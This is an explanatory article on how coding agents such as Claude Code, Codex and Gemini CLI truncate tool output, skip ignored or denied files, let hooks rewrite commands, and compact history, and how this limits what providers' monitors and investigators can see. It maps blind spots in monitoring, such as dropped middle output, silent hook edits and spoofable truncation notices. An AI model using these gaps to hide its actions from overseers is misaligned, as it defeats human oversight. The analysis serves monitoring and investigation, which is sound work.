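# What coding agents cut, skip or summarize before the model provider sees it

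## What reaches the provider when a coding agent runs on a user's own machine?

A coding agent is a program that does software work by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions specified in its output. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The client runs on the user's machine, where it takes the user's instructions, executes commands, edits files and builds each request to the model. The model runs on the servers of the provider, the company that serves it. The provider learns about events on the user's machine only from the text that the client includes in those requests.

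That text is incomplete, which matters for monitoring and for investigations. Providers use classifiers, models or people to check their traffic for misuse by users or misbehaviour by the model. Investigators may want to reconstruct a session after something has gone wrong. How much either group can see depends on how the client and the model exchange text.

### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Some recent models have a window of a million tokens.

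*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the Codex client puts in the first request of a session: standing instructions for the model, a description of each tool the model may request, the permissions in force, any instructions the user has saved in files, the working directory, the type of shell, and finally the user's message. The provider therefore receives a few facts about the machine before the agent has done anything. In Bolin's example, the directory path includes his user name.

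The model can respond with a final answer, which ends the loop until the user writes again. Or it can respond with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance the shell tool and a command to run. The model has no means of running the command itself. The client runs it, collects the output and sends that text back in the next request as the tool result. The model reads the result and produces either an answer or another tool call. (A few tools, such as Codex's web search, run on the provider's side, so their results start out there.)

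A tool call only requests an action. If the user refuses permission, the model gets a rejection message in place of the tool's usual output, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Someone reading the traffic therefore has to check the tool result to learn whether the command ran.

The number of times the loop runs per task varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions collected from 43 developers. A user's task took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median task took only 2 tool calls and the top one percent took 113 or more. The sessions come from the research group's own daily work, so the exact figures may not apply to other users, though a small share of their tasks probably also take far more calls than the rest.

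### Why the client sends the history again

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the input to each call must include all the session information the model needs. Normally the client supplies it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which programs call Claude, says the interface is stateless and tells developers to send the full conversation every time. Codex also worked this way in January 2026. According to Bolin, each new prompt began with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the latest items.

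If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens and the client resends the earlier ones every time, it sends *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* tokens in all, or *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. A session of 100 steps that adds 1,000 tokens at each step sends about five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Zhu and colleagues measured the same imbalance within single steps, with medians of about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output.

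Resending the conversation with each request is wasteful, but it is convenient for anyone reading the requests afterwards. As long as the client has removed nothing, one late request contains the whole conversation up to that point.

Some clients no longer resend the whole conversation with every request, though. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, April 2026) reported that most Codex traffic had moved to a persistent connection. The server keeps the earlier conversation in memory while the connection lasts, and the client sends only what is new. The change also let OpenAI run some of its safety classifiers on the new input alone. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* offers developers the same arrangement. Anthropic followed with a test version called message threads on November 2, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A thread expires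 five minutes after its last request. The announcement does not mention Claude Code.

Under either arrangement the provider receives each piece of text at least once, but resending delivers more copies. A provider that has lost an early request can then find the same text in a later one, whereas with incremental sending it must have kept every piece and be able to join them. The server's working memory is a poor substitute for an archive. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, the service does not write that memory to disk, and a request that refers to a lost response fails if the customer has also turned storage off. The client can recover by sending the full history again if it has kept a copy.

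Because the client supplies the conversation history, it can also write that history itself. Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude. Its newest models put some limits on this. Claude returns its reasoning to the client in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the client sends back with the rest of the history. If the client has altered the instructions, tool descriptions or messages that came before such a block, the API returns an error. Since November 2026, this check has applied to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2. The check only compares a request with earlier requests, so it does not detect a tool result that the client shortened before first sending it.

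### Four layers of a session

Several steps separate what happens in a session from the provider's record of it, and text can go missing at each one.

*Machine events* are everything that happened on the computer, including the files touched and the hosts contacted by programs the agent started. This layer has no natural boundary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can run any command the user could run.

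The *local log* is the session file that the client writes on the user's machine. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex both log the user's messages, the model's visible text, tool calls with their arguments, tool results, the model's encrypted reasoning, and a timestamp for every event.

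The *requests sent* are the texts that left the user's machine. The *provider record* is what the provider has kept of those requests and its own responses. How long the provider keeps them depends on the product and the customer's contract, and under some contracts it stores nothing.

In an example from Anthropic, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first returns a tool call for the client to run `npm test`, which shows three failures. It then returns tool calls to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`. Next it returns tool calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a short message saying the bug is fixed. The session takes four model calls, so the client sends four requests, and the later ones resend earlier content.

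| Layer | The first test run | The edit to `auth.ts` |
|---|---|---|
| Machine events | Every process the command started, every file those processes read or wrote, every host they contacted | The file on disk before and after, and anything that reacted to the change |
| Local log | The command, the tool result and the times | The edit call and its result; Claude Code also saves a copy of the file as it was before |
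| Requests sent | The command and the tool result, in requests 2, 3 and 4 | The edit call and its result, in request 4 only |
| Provider record | The same text, if kept, and the response in which the model asked for the command | The same text, if kept, and the response in which the model asked for the edit |

The provider can work out much more in one column than in the other. It can compute the new version of `auth.ts` after the edit, because it received the file's contents when the client sent the result of the read, and it has the arguments of the edit call. This assumes that the client sent the whole file and that nothing else changed it in the meantime.

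`npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and that script may start a database, write temporary files or download a package. If the script prints only three failures, the client has only those failures to send. The copies that Claude Code saves don't help either, since Anthropic notes that they cover file changes but not effects on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

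Across the four requests, the agent sends the output of the first test run three times, the two source files twice, and the output of the second test run once. None of the requests includes the closing message, but the provider already has it because its own model generated it.

The provider can read some data that an investigator with the complete local log cannot. The model's reasoning, for example, originates on the provider's servers and reaches the user's machine in encrypted form, which the provider can decrypt.

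### Three kinds of absence

If an investigator can't find a piece of text in a later request of a session, there are three possible explanations, and who might still have the text depends on which one is true.

The client can't log or send what a program never prints. If a test script silently contacts an outside server, the contact doesn't appear in the local log, the requests to the provider or the provider's record. Only something that watches the machine or the network directly could have caught it. The client also never receives output that a command discards. If a model runs `npm test | tail -20`, the client gets only the last twenty lines, though the command itself shows that there was more.

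Some text is **cut before sending**, meaning that the client could have sent it but did not. Most often, the client truncates a tool result to a fixed size. If the test suite had printed 50,000 lines, the model and the provider might have received only a fraction of them. The client also leaves binary, ignored or forbidden files out of searches, listings and reads. An interrupted session can also keep a tool result from being sent, because the result goes out with the next request and there may not be one. The provider never receives any of this text, so it is missing from the provider's records however long they are kept. A copy may survive on the user's machine, depending on what the client wrote to disk before making the cut.

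**Dropped from later requests.** The client sent the text one or more times, then stopped because the history was outgrowing the context window. Context compaction replaces earlier conversation with a shorter version so that the session can continue. One form, pruning, deletes old tool results and leaves a marker without a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) points out that agents commonly keep the full history in storage even though they send only the compacted version from then on. If the user in the example carries on all afternoon and the client compacts just before request 60, the first test output will be in requests 2 to 59, while request 60 may contain only a sentence about a bug in `auth.ts`. The model can no longer read the output, but the provider received it 58 times and can look it up if it kept any of those requests.

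With incremental sending, the client sends the output only once, and the server supplies it to the model at each later step. After compaction, the model no longer reads the output, and the provider's only copy is in that one early request. The output still counts as text the client dropped later, since the provider did receive it.

Subagents are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. In Claude Code, they work in their own context window, and Anthropic explains that their tool calls stay out of the main conversation, which gets back only a summary. Someone who reads only the main conversation will therefore see a gap that resembles compaction. But the provider still receives the subagent's tool calls and results, because the subagent has to call the model too. They arrive in separate requests, which anyone reconstructing the work has to find and match to the right session.

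## What do clients cut or skip before anything is sent?

Most of the text that clients cut before sending is shell command output. A test suite or package installation can print hundreds of thousands of characters, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all limit how much of that they send.

Clients have good reasons to cut long logs. At roughly four characters per token, a 400,000-character log is about 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as the median history in Zhu and colleagues' sessions. A client that sent the whole log once and resent it in 20 later requests would send about 2.1 million tokens for a single test run. The model would also have to find the few useful lines among thousands of routine ones.

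### How Claude Code shortens shell output

While a command runs, Claude Code writes the command's output to a working file on the user's machine, and it kills the command if the output passes 5 GB. When the command finishes, Claude Code builds the tool result from part of that file. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the size of the result depends on whether the command succeeded.

The client sends the output of a successful command in full if it is no longer than about 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, the client saves it to a file and sends only the file's path and a short preview from the start of the output. The provider therefore receives much less from a command that prints 31,000 characters than from one that prints 29,000.

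When a failed command's output exceeds about 10,000 characters, the client sends an excerpt of about that length, taken from the beginning and the end, and gives no file path.

Programs return a number called an exit code when they finish. Zero means success, and Claude Code generally treats anything else as a failure. It makes an exception for code 1 from a few commands such as `grep` and `diff`, where it only means that nothing matched or that two files differ. Test runners normally return a nonzero code when a test fails, so the tighter limit applies to the log of a failed test run, which an investigator will probably care about more than the log of a run in which every test passed.

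The way the model writes a command can change how the client classifies it. A shell usually reports the exit code of the last program in a pipeline. If the model runs `npm test | tee test.log`, which displays the output and saves a copy, the exit code comes from `tee`, which succeeds even when the tests fail. Claude Code would then presumably apply the 30,000-character limit to a failed test run.

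Claude Code's `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` setting has a reported default of 30,000 characters and a reported maximum of 150,000. As of October 2026, Anthropic describes it as the amount of output the client reads back from the working file. Raising it doesn't send more text to the model. A newer setting, `bashOutputMaxChars`, can increase the amount sent for successful commands, up to 128,000 characters.

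The older setting still affects failed commands, because the client cuts their excerpt from the part it has read back. Anthropic doesn't specify which part of a long output that is. If the client reads back the first 30,000 characters of a 400,000-character log, the excerpt ends at character 30,000 and omits the summary at the bottom of the log. A reader could easily mistake the excerpt's last lines for the end of the test run.

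Claude Code gives a command two minutes to finish by default, and the model can set a limit of up to ten. When the time runs out, Claude Code usually moves the command to the background, where it keeps running. The tool result then contains a notice and the path of the file collecting its output. Whatever the command prints after that stays on the user's machine until the model reads the file.

### Codex, Gemini CLI and other clients

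Codex keeps the beginning and end of a long output and drops the middle. A separate buffer limits how much output Codex holds while a command is still running, so very long output can lose text at two points. OpenAI has changed these limits over time, but it publishes the client's source code, so an investigator who knows which version ran can look up the limits that applied.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* listed a default limit of 40,000 characters per tool result in August 2026. Users can change the limit or set it to zero to turn truncation off. By default, background commands finish silently, and Gemini CLI passes their output to the model automatically only if the user has chosen that option.

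Google also lists finer controls for an experimental context manager that is off by default. They cap a large tool result at 10,000 tokens, and a model summarizes any result over 20,000. The same settings include masking, which hides old tool results and is therefore a form of pruning rather than truncation. Masking protects the most recent 50,000 tokens of tool output and starts only when it can remove at least 30,000 tokens of older output.

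Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps only the end of a long terminal output. In *Terminal output truncated*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a user describes a script that prints code changes for the agent to review. After an update, the output began with a notice that about 85 KB had been "dropped from beginning", so the agent was reviewing only the later part of the changes. A reply says Cursor added the limit to avoid performance problems and that no setting turned it off. It suggests using an older version of the terminal or redirecting the output to a file.

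Many developers build their own agents and may take their rule for cutting output from example code. Vercel, a web hosting company, publishes a sample shell tool that keeps the last part of a long output and adds a notice. The tool returns only a program's standard output. Programs usually write error messages to a separate stream, so unless the surrounding software merges the two, the model never receives those messages and the notice doesn't mention them.

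To know which limits applied to a session, you need both the client's version and the user's settings. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code by default puts its version number at the start of the standing instructions it sends. Anthropic can work out the default limits from that number, but not whether the user has changed them.

### What survives of a 400,000-character log

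Suppose a test run prints 400,000 characters and the client keeps 30,000 of them, or 7.5%. Whether those include an important line depends on where the line is in the output and which part the client keeps.

| Part kept | Characters kept | Line at 10,000 | Line at 200,000 | Line at 395,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 30,000 | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| End | 370,001 to 400,000 | Lost | Lost | Kept |
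| Half from each end | 1 to 15,000 and 385,001 to 400,000 | Kept | Lost | Kept |

Each method keeps 7.5% of the log, so the choice between them matters only because important lines are more likely to appear in some places than others. A compiler's first error often causes dozens of later ones, so the start of its log is valuable, while test runners tend to list their failures at the end. Keeping both ends is a sensible compromise for a client that can't determine what kind of program it is running.

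Splitting the space evenly between the start and the end leaves each with only half. A line at character 20,000 that would survive if the client kept only the start is then cut. The split can also be uneven. By default, Gemini CLI's experimental context manager fills a quarter of a shortened message with text from the original's beginning. If the rest came from the end, a 30,000-character excerpt would consist of the first 7,500 characters and the last 22,500.

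All three methods drop the middle of the output every time. If the model runs the same test suite ten times, it gets roughly the same beginning and end each time, so ten runs don't give the provider a fuller picture than one. Unexpected events are also likely to be in the middle. In a package installation log, for example, a line about a script that one of the packages ran could be anywhere among the routine messages.

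The same 400,000 characters fare differently in actual clients:

- In Claude Code with default settings, a successful run leaves the provider with a short preview and a file path.
- A failed run in Claude Code leaves about 10,000 characters, or 2.5%.
- Gemini CLI sends at most 40,000 characters, or 10%.

The 7.5% figure is a fair illustration of a 30,000-character cap, but it is three times the share Anthropic would receive from a failed test run.

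### Notices and saved copies

Most clients insert a notice where they have cut something. The notice becomes part of the tool result, so the provider receives it and can find it later. Cursor's notice gives the approximate size of the missing part and whether it came from the beginning or the end, so the provider can estimate the original length. Vercel's sample gives only the number of characters it kept, so the provider can't tell how much longer the original was.

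Claude Code's notices vary from tool to tool. Its Read tool, which returns a file's contents, shows only the first page if the file is too large. It adds a notice with the words "PARTIAL view" and states how much of the file the model received. Its Glob tool, which finds files by name, returns at most 100 and flags the result if there were more.

Other losses leave no such mark. On Linux, a user can cap the memory that Claude Code's commands may use. The operating system kills any command that goes over the cap, and Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mention the cap. The record then contains the output of a command that stopped early, but not the reason it stopped.

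A truncation notice is text inside a tool result, so a script could print a similar line and make the result look as if the client had shortened it. To check, a reader can compare the result's length with the client's known limit.

Claude Code's saved copies let the model retrieve the missing text. If a successful run produces the 400,000-character log, the model gets the preview and the path. It can then search the saved file for "warning" and read 200 lines around one of the matches. The search and the read each produce a new tool result, which the client sends to the provider.

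The provider now has the preview, the matching lines and one longer passage. It can also work out where the passage belongs in the file, because the Read tool returns line numbers. But beyond the preview, it has only what the model looked up. If the model was searching for warnings, a line about an unfamiliar network address may still be only on the user's machine. If the model never opens the file, the provider gets only the preview.

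After a failed command, the model has no file path to follow. Its obvious options are to rerun the command, either with less output or with the output sent to a file of its own. But the second run may go differently. A test that fails only occasionally may pass, and a script that changes a database may find it already changed. The provider might then receive a complete and accurate account of the second run but little of the first.

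Claude Code applies a different limit to tools that run outside the client, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external services such as databases. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) explains that the client saves oversized MCP results to disk and sends a reference to the file. The cap used to be the same for every MCP tool, but since that release a server's developer can raise it for a particular tool, up to 500,000 characters. A database tool with the higher cap can deliver a 400,000-character schema in full, whereas a shell log of the same length arrives as a preview.

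### Results that a second model summarizes

Some clients have a model summarize a single tool result before the main model gets it. As with other cuts, the main model receives only the shortened result, but a provider may still receive the full result through the summarizing model.

Gemini CLI has an optional setting that summarizes shell output. The user sets a token budget for the summary, such as 2,000 tokens, and Google lists a configuration for the job that uses Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. Because Google serves that model, the client has to send Google the output, or at least part of it, in a separate request before the summary can go into the main conversation.

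Claude Code's WebFetch tool works similarly on web pages. The main model supplies an address and a question, and the client downloads the page. For most pages, a separate model call then answers the question, and the main model gets only the answer. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design" and warns that an answer may leave something out because the question didn't ask about it. An investigator who reads in the main conversation that a page doesn't mention a topic should look for the separate call before relying on that claim.

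WebFetch reads up to 100,000 characters of a page at a time, and the rest doesn't go into the separate call either. Since version 2.1.290, the result shows how much of a longer page went unread.

In both cases, whether the provider has the full text depends on who runs the summarizing model. If a client used a model on the user's own machine, the provider would receive only the summary.

### Ignored, binary and forbidden files

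Clients also leave out whole files. Most software projects have a `.gitignore` file, which lists the files that the version-control program Git should ignore. These typically include downloaded packages, build output, and local settings that contain passwords. Search tools often skip everything on the list. This saves tokens, since a project's downloaded packages can be many times larger than its own code. It also makes searches more accurate, because generated files often fill the results with duplicates of the original code.

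Gemini CLI skips files listed in `.gitignore` by default when searching, so a list that developers usually write only to keep files out of a shared repository also affects what the provider receives. Users can list other files for the agent to skip in a separate `.geminiignore` file.

Claude Code's Grep tool, which searches file contents, skips ignored files unless the model gives the exact path, but its Glob tool, which lists files, includes them by default. As a result, the provider can receive an ignored file's name from a listing but none of its contents from a search.

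The operating system also affects how Claude Code searches, so two developers can ask the same question about the same project and leave different traces. As of October 2026, Claude Code offers Grep and Glob by default on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the model normally searches by running `find` and `grep` through the shell, and the client substitutes its own built-in versions of those programs. Whether an ignored file appears there depends on how the built-in versions work and which options the model adds.

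By default, Claude Code's Grep tool returns only the names of matching files. A search for "password" could send the provider the names of twelve files that contain the word without sending any of their lines. Before version 2.1.208, Grep returned "No files found" when it couldn't process a search pattern, so that result from an older version doesn't prove the text was absent.

Claude Code's Grep tool uses a search program called ripgrep, and so does Gemini CLI by default. To avoid searching binary files, which hold non-text data such as programs, images and compressed archives, ripgrep normally stops searching a file when it finds a zero byte. Text files rarely contain one, so this check is usually right, and it is quick. But it can also make ripgrep skip the rest of a log file that has one stray zero byte.

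Clients convert some binary files instead of skipping them. Claude Code sends images as images, but shrinks and recompresses large ones first. This can make small print in a screenshot unreadable, and the provider receives only the reduced version. The client reads PDFs of more than ten pages in parts of at most 20 pages. When the model monitors a live data feed, the client replaces each binary message with a short placeholder that gives the message's size.

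The provider may also lack the contents of a file that the agent edited. Claude Code requires older Claude models to read a file before changing it. Newer ones can often edit a file they haven't read, as long as reading it wouldn't require the user's permission. The edit call contains the old passage and its replacement. If the model got the old passage from a search result or guessed it from similar code, the provider has those few lines but not the rest of the file.

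Deny rules are instead meant to keep secrets from the model. A sample configuration from Anthropic bars Claude Code from reading a folder named `secrets` and any file named `.env`, where programs commonly keep passwords and access keys. The *built in tools* documentation for Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar list of forbidden paths for the agent's search tool.

If the client blocks the model's request to read `.env`, the provider's record still contains the request and the file's name. But search results look the same whether the tool silently skipped `.env` or the file didn't exist.

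### How hidden files still reach the provider

Ignore lists and deny rules apply to particular tools, and the shell gives the agent other ways to reach the same files. For example, a project's ignore list might include its `.env` file, which contains a database address with the password in it. When the model uses Grep to search for `DATABASE_URL`, it finds only the source code that uses the setting, so the password stays on the machine. But if the model then runs the tests, the database rejects the connection, and the error message prints the full address, the client sends the password to the provider in the tool result.

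A deny rule probably wouldn't have prevented this. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file applies to the file and search tools and certain shell commands. But the model ran `npm test` without ever trying to read `.env` itself, and the test program read the file as it was supposed to.

Kiro's documentation tells the model to use the built-in search tool instead of running `grep` in the shell. The built-in tool applies the ignore list to its searches, but its filter has no effect if the model runs `grep` anyway.

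Operating-system restrictions reach further. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a sandbox, a restricted environment whose settings determine which files the agent can access. A sandbox that blocks `.env` can block it for every program the agent starts. But the tests in the example need that file, so they would then fail for a different reason. A developer who wants working tests without exposing the real password has to give the tests a separate one whose exposure would do no harm.

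Environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to programs, often include access keys. Gemini CLI can remove variables that look like secrets, but this feature is off by default and doesn't help if a program reads the same key from a file and prints it.

The provider's record is therefore a poor guide to which files the agent touched. An error message can contain a file's most sensitive line even if the file is absent from every search and listing. A command can also read files without their contents reaching the provider. If the model runs `tar -czf backup.tgz .` to pack a project into an archive, the command reads every file it can in the folder, including those on the ignore list. It normally prints nothing, so the provider receives only the command and an empty result.

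### Hooks that rewrite commands and output

A hook is a program that the user installs and the client runs automatically at a set point, such as after every tool call. Hooks can record what the agent does or block a dangerous command. Some can also change the text that passes between the model and the machine.

Claude Code's hooks can replace at least some tool results. The evidence is indirect and comes from a restriction that Anthropic (2026) introduced on November 9. In the cloud version of Cowork, another of its agent products, a hook that runs after a tool call can no longer replace the user's answer to a question or the text of a plan, so Claude reads the originals.

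A user might install such a hook to save tokens by removing progress bars from build logs, or to redact passwords. The provider then receives the edited text, which looks like ordinary output unless the hook adds its own notice. The provider also can't rely on length to detect the edit, because a shortened log may be well below the client's limit.

Gemini CLI lets hooks intervene at more points. According to Google, a hook can modify a tool call before it runs or a prompt before it is sent to the model. Unlike truncation, changing a tool call means that the output comes from a command the model didn't write. For example, if the model calls `npm test` and a hook changes it to `npm test -- --silent`, the client runs the second version, but Google's copy of the model's response still contains `npm test`.

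Claude Code also limits output from hooks. Since spring 2026, it has saved hook output of more than 50,000 characters to disk and sent a preview and a file path instead. Anthropic announced this in the same release that changed the limits for MCP tools. A hook that adds detailed security warnings to the conversation can therefore have most of them cut before they reach the provider.

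## How does context compaction work, and how often does it happen?

Even if the client shortens every tool result, a long session eventually fills the model's context window. The client then has to shrink the history before it can call the model again. By then, it has already sent the provider most of the text it removes.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) sorts compaction methods into three groups. Masking, also called pruning, drops text by a fixed rule, such as clearing old tool results. Summarization has a model rewrite the history in fewer words. Learned compaction uses a model its developer trained for the job. Summarization is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

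*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. Seven of them have a model summarize the conversation history once it passes a size threshold. Mini-SWE-Agent, a small research agent, never compacts, so its latest request always contains the whole conversation.

### One compaction from start to finish

Suppose the user who asked for a fix in `auth.ts` keeps working all afternoon in Claude Code, with the context window set to 200,000 tokens. The model responds to request 59 with a tool call to run the tests again, and the client now has the result.

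Before each model call, the client compares the size of the history with a threshold. Barbaste and colleagues report that Claude Code compacts when it estimates that the history is within 13,000 tokens of filling the "effective" window. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) recorded the requests that several clients sent and found that Claude Code compacted at about 168,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window. The two findings roughly agree if the effective window excludes the 20,000 tokens that Busch and colleagues reserved for the model's output, since 200,000 − 20,000 − 13,000 = 167,000.

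Once the history passes the threshold, the client sends it to a model and asks for a summary. Claude Code replaces any images with short markers before sending it. The client then replaces the conversation with the summary and adds a message to mark the boundary. Barbaste and colleagues learned of these steps from a publicly circulating copy of Claude Code's source, so the current version may differ.

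Finally, the client puts some material back. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it reloads the standing instructions, the main project instructions and its saved memory from disk. It also rereads up to five files that the model had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, the client restores only its path, so the reread files add at most 25,000 tokens. The client reloads folder-specific instructions when the model next opens a matching file.

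The client rereads these files from disk, so the new request contains their current versions. If another program has changed `auth.ts` since the model last read it, the provider receives the changed text without any indication of when it changed.

The token counts in this table are invented, but they follow the procedure above.

| Part of the input | Request 59 | Summary request | Request 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
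| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Project instructions | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| User's messages | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Model's text and tool calls | 44,000 | 44,500 | 0 |
| Tool results | 101,000 | 103,500 | 0 |
| Instruction to summarize | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Summary | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Reread files | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | **165,000** | **169,000** | **29,000** |

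The summary request is the largest of the three. In it, the client sends the provider nearly the whole conversation one last time, so it is an obvious place to look for the lost text. It doesn't include screenshots, because the client has already replaced them with markers.

From request 60 on, the history grows again from 29,000 tokens. At the next compaction, the model summarizes the first summary along with everything that came after it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, clients don't go back to the full history each time because summarizing it for every user message would be too slow and expensive. At the prices they give for Claude Fable 5, condensing 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13, and writing the summary would take about 26 minutes.

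### How clients differ

Codex can compact the conversation history at two points, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026). If the history is already too long when a user message arrives, Codex compacts it before starting the turn, which is all the work that follows that message. If tool results push the history past the limit during the turn, Codex compacts it then and continues the task.

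Tirmazi and colleagues give an example of a mid-turn compaction. A user asks Codex to fix an error in `main.py`. The model reads the file, edits it and runs the tests. The long test output takes the history over the limit, so compaction happens just when the model needs the details of that output. If the summary omits them, the model may have to run the tests again.

When Codex compacts, it keeps the most recent user messages word for word, up to a token budget, so its next request may still contain the user's exact instructions after the model's own text and the tool results are gone. Users can set the limit that triggers compaction to at most 90% of the context window. Busch and colleagues saw Codex compact at about 145,000 tokens when they set the window to 200,000, and at 170,000 to 190,000 with the default window, so an investigator can't determine where a compaction happened from the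 cap alone.

Claude Code tries measures that take less compute before it asks for a summary. It trims old tool results and saves large ones to disk, which can postpone the summary or make it unnecessary. Busch and colleagues cite a study that describes five layers of such measures, with the full summary as the last. A tool result can therefore disappear from Claude Code's requests well before any summary appears, and an investigator who looks only for summaries would miss the removal.

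Barbaste and colleagues found that Gemini CLI compacts earlier, when the history passes 50% of the model's token limit, and keeps the latest 30% of the history unchanged. With a limit of one million tokens, it would start compacting at about 500,000, keep the latest 150,000 or so, and have the model condense the other 350,000.

Gemini CLI cuts the conversation history to fit a token budget, then requests a summary with labelled XML sections. Unlike in the `auth.ts` example, the summary request may therefore already lack part of the conversation. Rombaut reports that the client also checks its own summary.

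Aider, an open-source agent, has a much lower default threshold. It starts summarizing when the chat history exceeds 1,024 tokens and keeps the newer half unchanged. Users can assign the summaries to a cheaper model. If that model belongs to another company, the main provider receives the summary but not the request that produced it.

### Pruning old tool results

OpenCode, another open-source agent, can prune old tool results as well as summarize. Rombaut reports that it keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older results with markers. For example, if a session contains five results of 12,000, 25,000, 8,000, 20,000 and 10,000 tokens, from oldest to newest, OpenCode keeps the last three, which total 38,000 tokens. It replaces the two oldest with markers, which frees about 37,000 tokens.

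Pruning leaves the tool calls in place, so anyone reading the next request can still see that the model ran `npm test`, but not what the command printed. Pruning also doesn't involve a summary request, so the provider gets no extra copy of the text before it is removed. Pruning is off by default in OpenCode 1.19.3, the version Busch and colleagues tested, so an investigator needs the user's settings to know whether a session should contain markers.

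A model can still perform well after pruning. Busch and colleagues cite a test by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) on real software bugs, in which agents that replaced older results with placeholders solved about as many tasks as agents that summarized them, at half the cost.

Pruning the history a little at every step costs money. Providers charge less for the beginning of a request if it exactly repeats the beginning of an earlier one, because their servers can reuse stored computation. Any change to the history ends the discount for everything after that point. *CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that fresh input cost about five to six times as much as repeated input for the models it studied.

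For example, suppose fresh input costs five times as much as repeated input, and a client deletes 20,000 tokens at the start of a 150,000-token history. The next request sends the remaining 130,000 tokens at full price, which costs as much as 650,000 repeated tokens, instead of 150,000 without pruning. Each later request saves the cost of only 20,000 repeated tokens, so the client needs 25 of them to recover the extra cost. It is therefore better to remove text rarely and in large blocks, as Gemini CLI's experimental masking does.

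Tool output is the natural target for compaction because it takes up so much space. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the model GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, tool results made up 56.0% of the context and tool calls another 28.0%. Everything else, including instructions and the model's reasoning, made up the remaining 16%. These shares come from one model on one benchmark, so an agent that mostly answers questions about code could have a different mix.

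Tool calls can be surprisingly long. If the model creates a new file, the call contains the file's full text. Nguyen and colleagues designed a compaction method, CliffCompaction, that shortens both calls and results without asking a model to rewrite anything. It keeps:

- the standing instructions, the first user message and the most recent turns in full;
- a short signature of each older tool call, usually the tool's name and the file or path it used;
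- older tool results of up to 500 characters;
- the first 300 characters of each older passage of the model's reasoning.

The signatures let the model fetch dropped results again. If the context no longer contains the text of `auth.ts` but still shows that the model read the file, the model can make the same call and get the text back. The provider then receives the file a second time. This works well for files that haven't changed, but rerunning a test may not reproduce the original output.

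CliffCompaction also never compacts its own output. Each compaction shortens only the text added since the last one and discards the shortened text from the previous compaction. This avoids summaries of summaries, but a signature from the first stretch of work is gone after the second compaction, so the model can no longer use it to fetch anything.

In the paper's own tests, CliffCompaction worked well unless the context was very small. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model Kimi K2.6 solved 59.16% of the tasks with no compaction, 61.42% when CliffCompaction started at 16,000 tokens, and 50.00% when it started at 8,000. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM 5.3 Flash running in Claude Code solved 76.69% of the tasks with CliffCompaction, against 70.97% with Claude Code's own compaction at a similar context size.

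Claude Code's source isn't open, so they put the method in a proxy, a program between the client and the provider that changes requests on the way. The local log may then show no compaction even though the provider's record shows a sharp drop in request size.

### Compaction on the provider's servers

In the `auth.ts` example, the client runs the compaction. It decides when to start, writes the instruction and builds the new history from the response. The provider's servers handle the summary request like any other model call, so someone reading the record has to recognize it from the instruction or from the sudden drop in the size of the next request.

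The provider can also compact the history itself. Codex can send the history to a dedicated OpenAI endpoint, `/responses/compact`, which returns a shorter version. Barbaste and colleagues found code for both methods in Codex. Busch and colleagues, who tested a later version, describe its compaction as server-side.

When compaction runs on the provider's servers, the provider knows exactly when it happened, because the client sends the request to a separate address. This helps an investigator, but Codex's public source code shows only how the client makes the request, not how OpenAI's servers decide what to keep. When Codex compacts locally, anyone can read the summary instruction in the client's code.

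Anthropic offers server-side compaction to developers who build their own agents. It can start automatically at a threshold, or whenever the developer's program requests it.

Either way, the provider receives the history before it gets shorter, though its retention rules still determine whether it keeps a copy.

### How often sessions are compacted

Zhu and colleagues also looked for compaction in their 4,265 sessions, which date from September 2025 to June 2026. They inferred it from the size of the model's input at each step. A drop counted as a compaction if it met three conditions:

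- The input shrank by at least 64,000 tokens in one step.
- Before the drop, it was at least 75% of the largest input seen in that session.
- In the next three steps, it didn't climb back to 75% of its size before the drop.

The `auth.ts` example would count. Its input falls from 165,000 tokens to 29,000, a drop of 136,000. At Claude Code's average growth of about 1,700 tokens per step, the input would be around 34,000 three steps later, far below the 124,000 that would rule it out.

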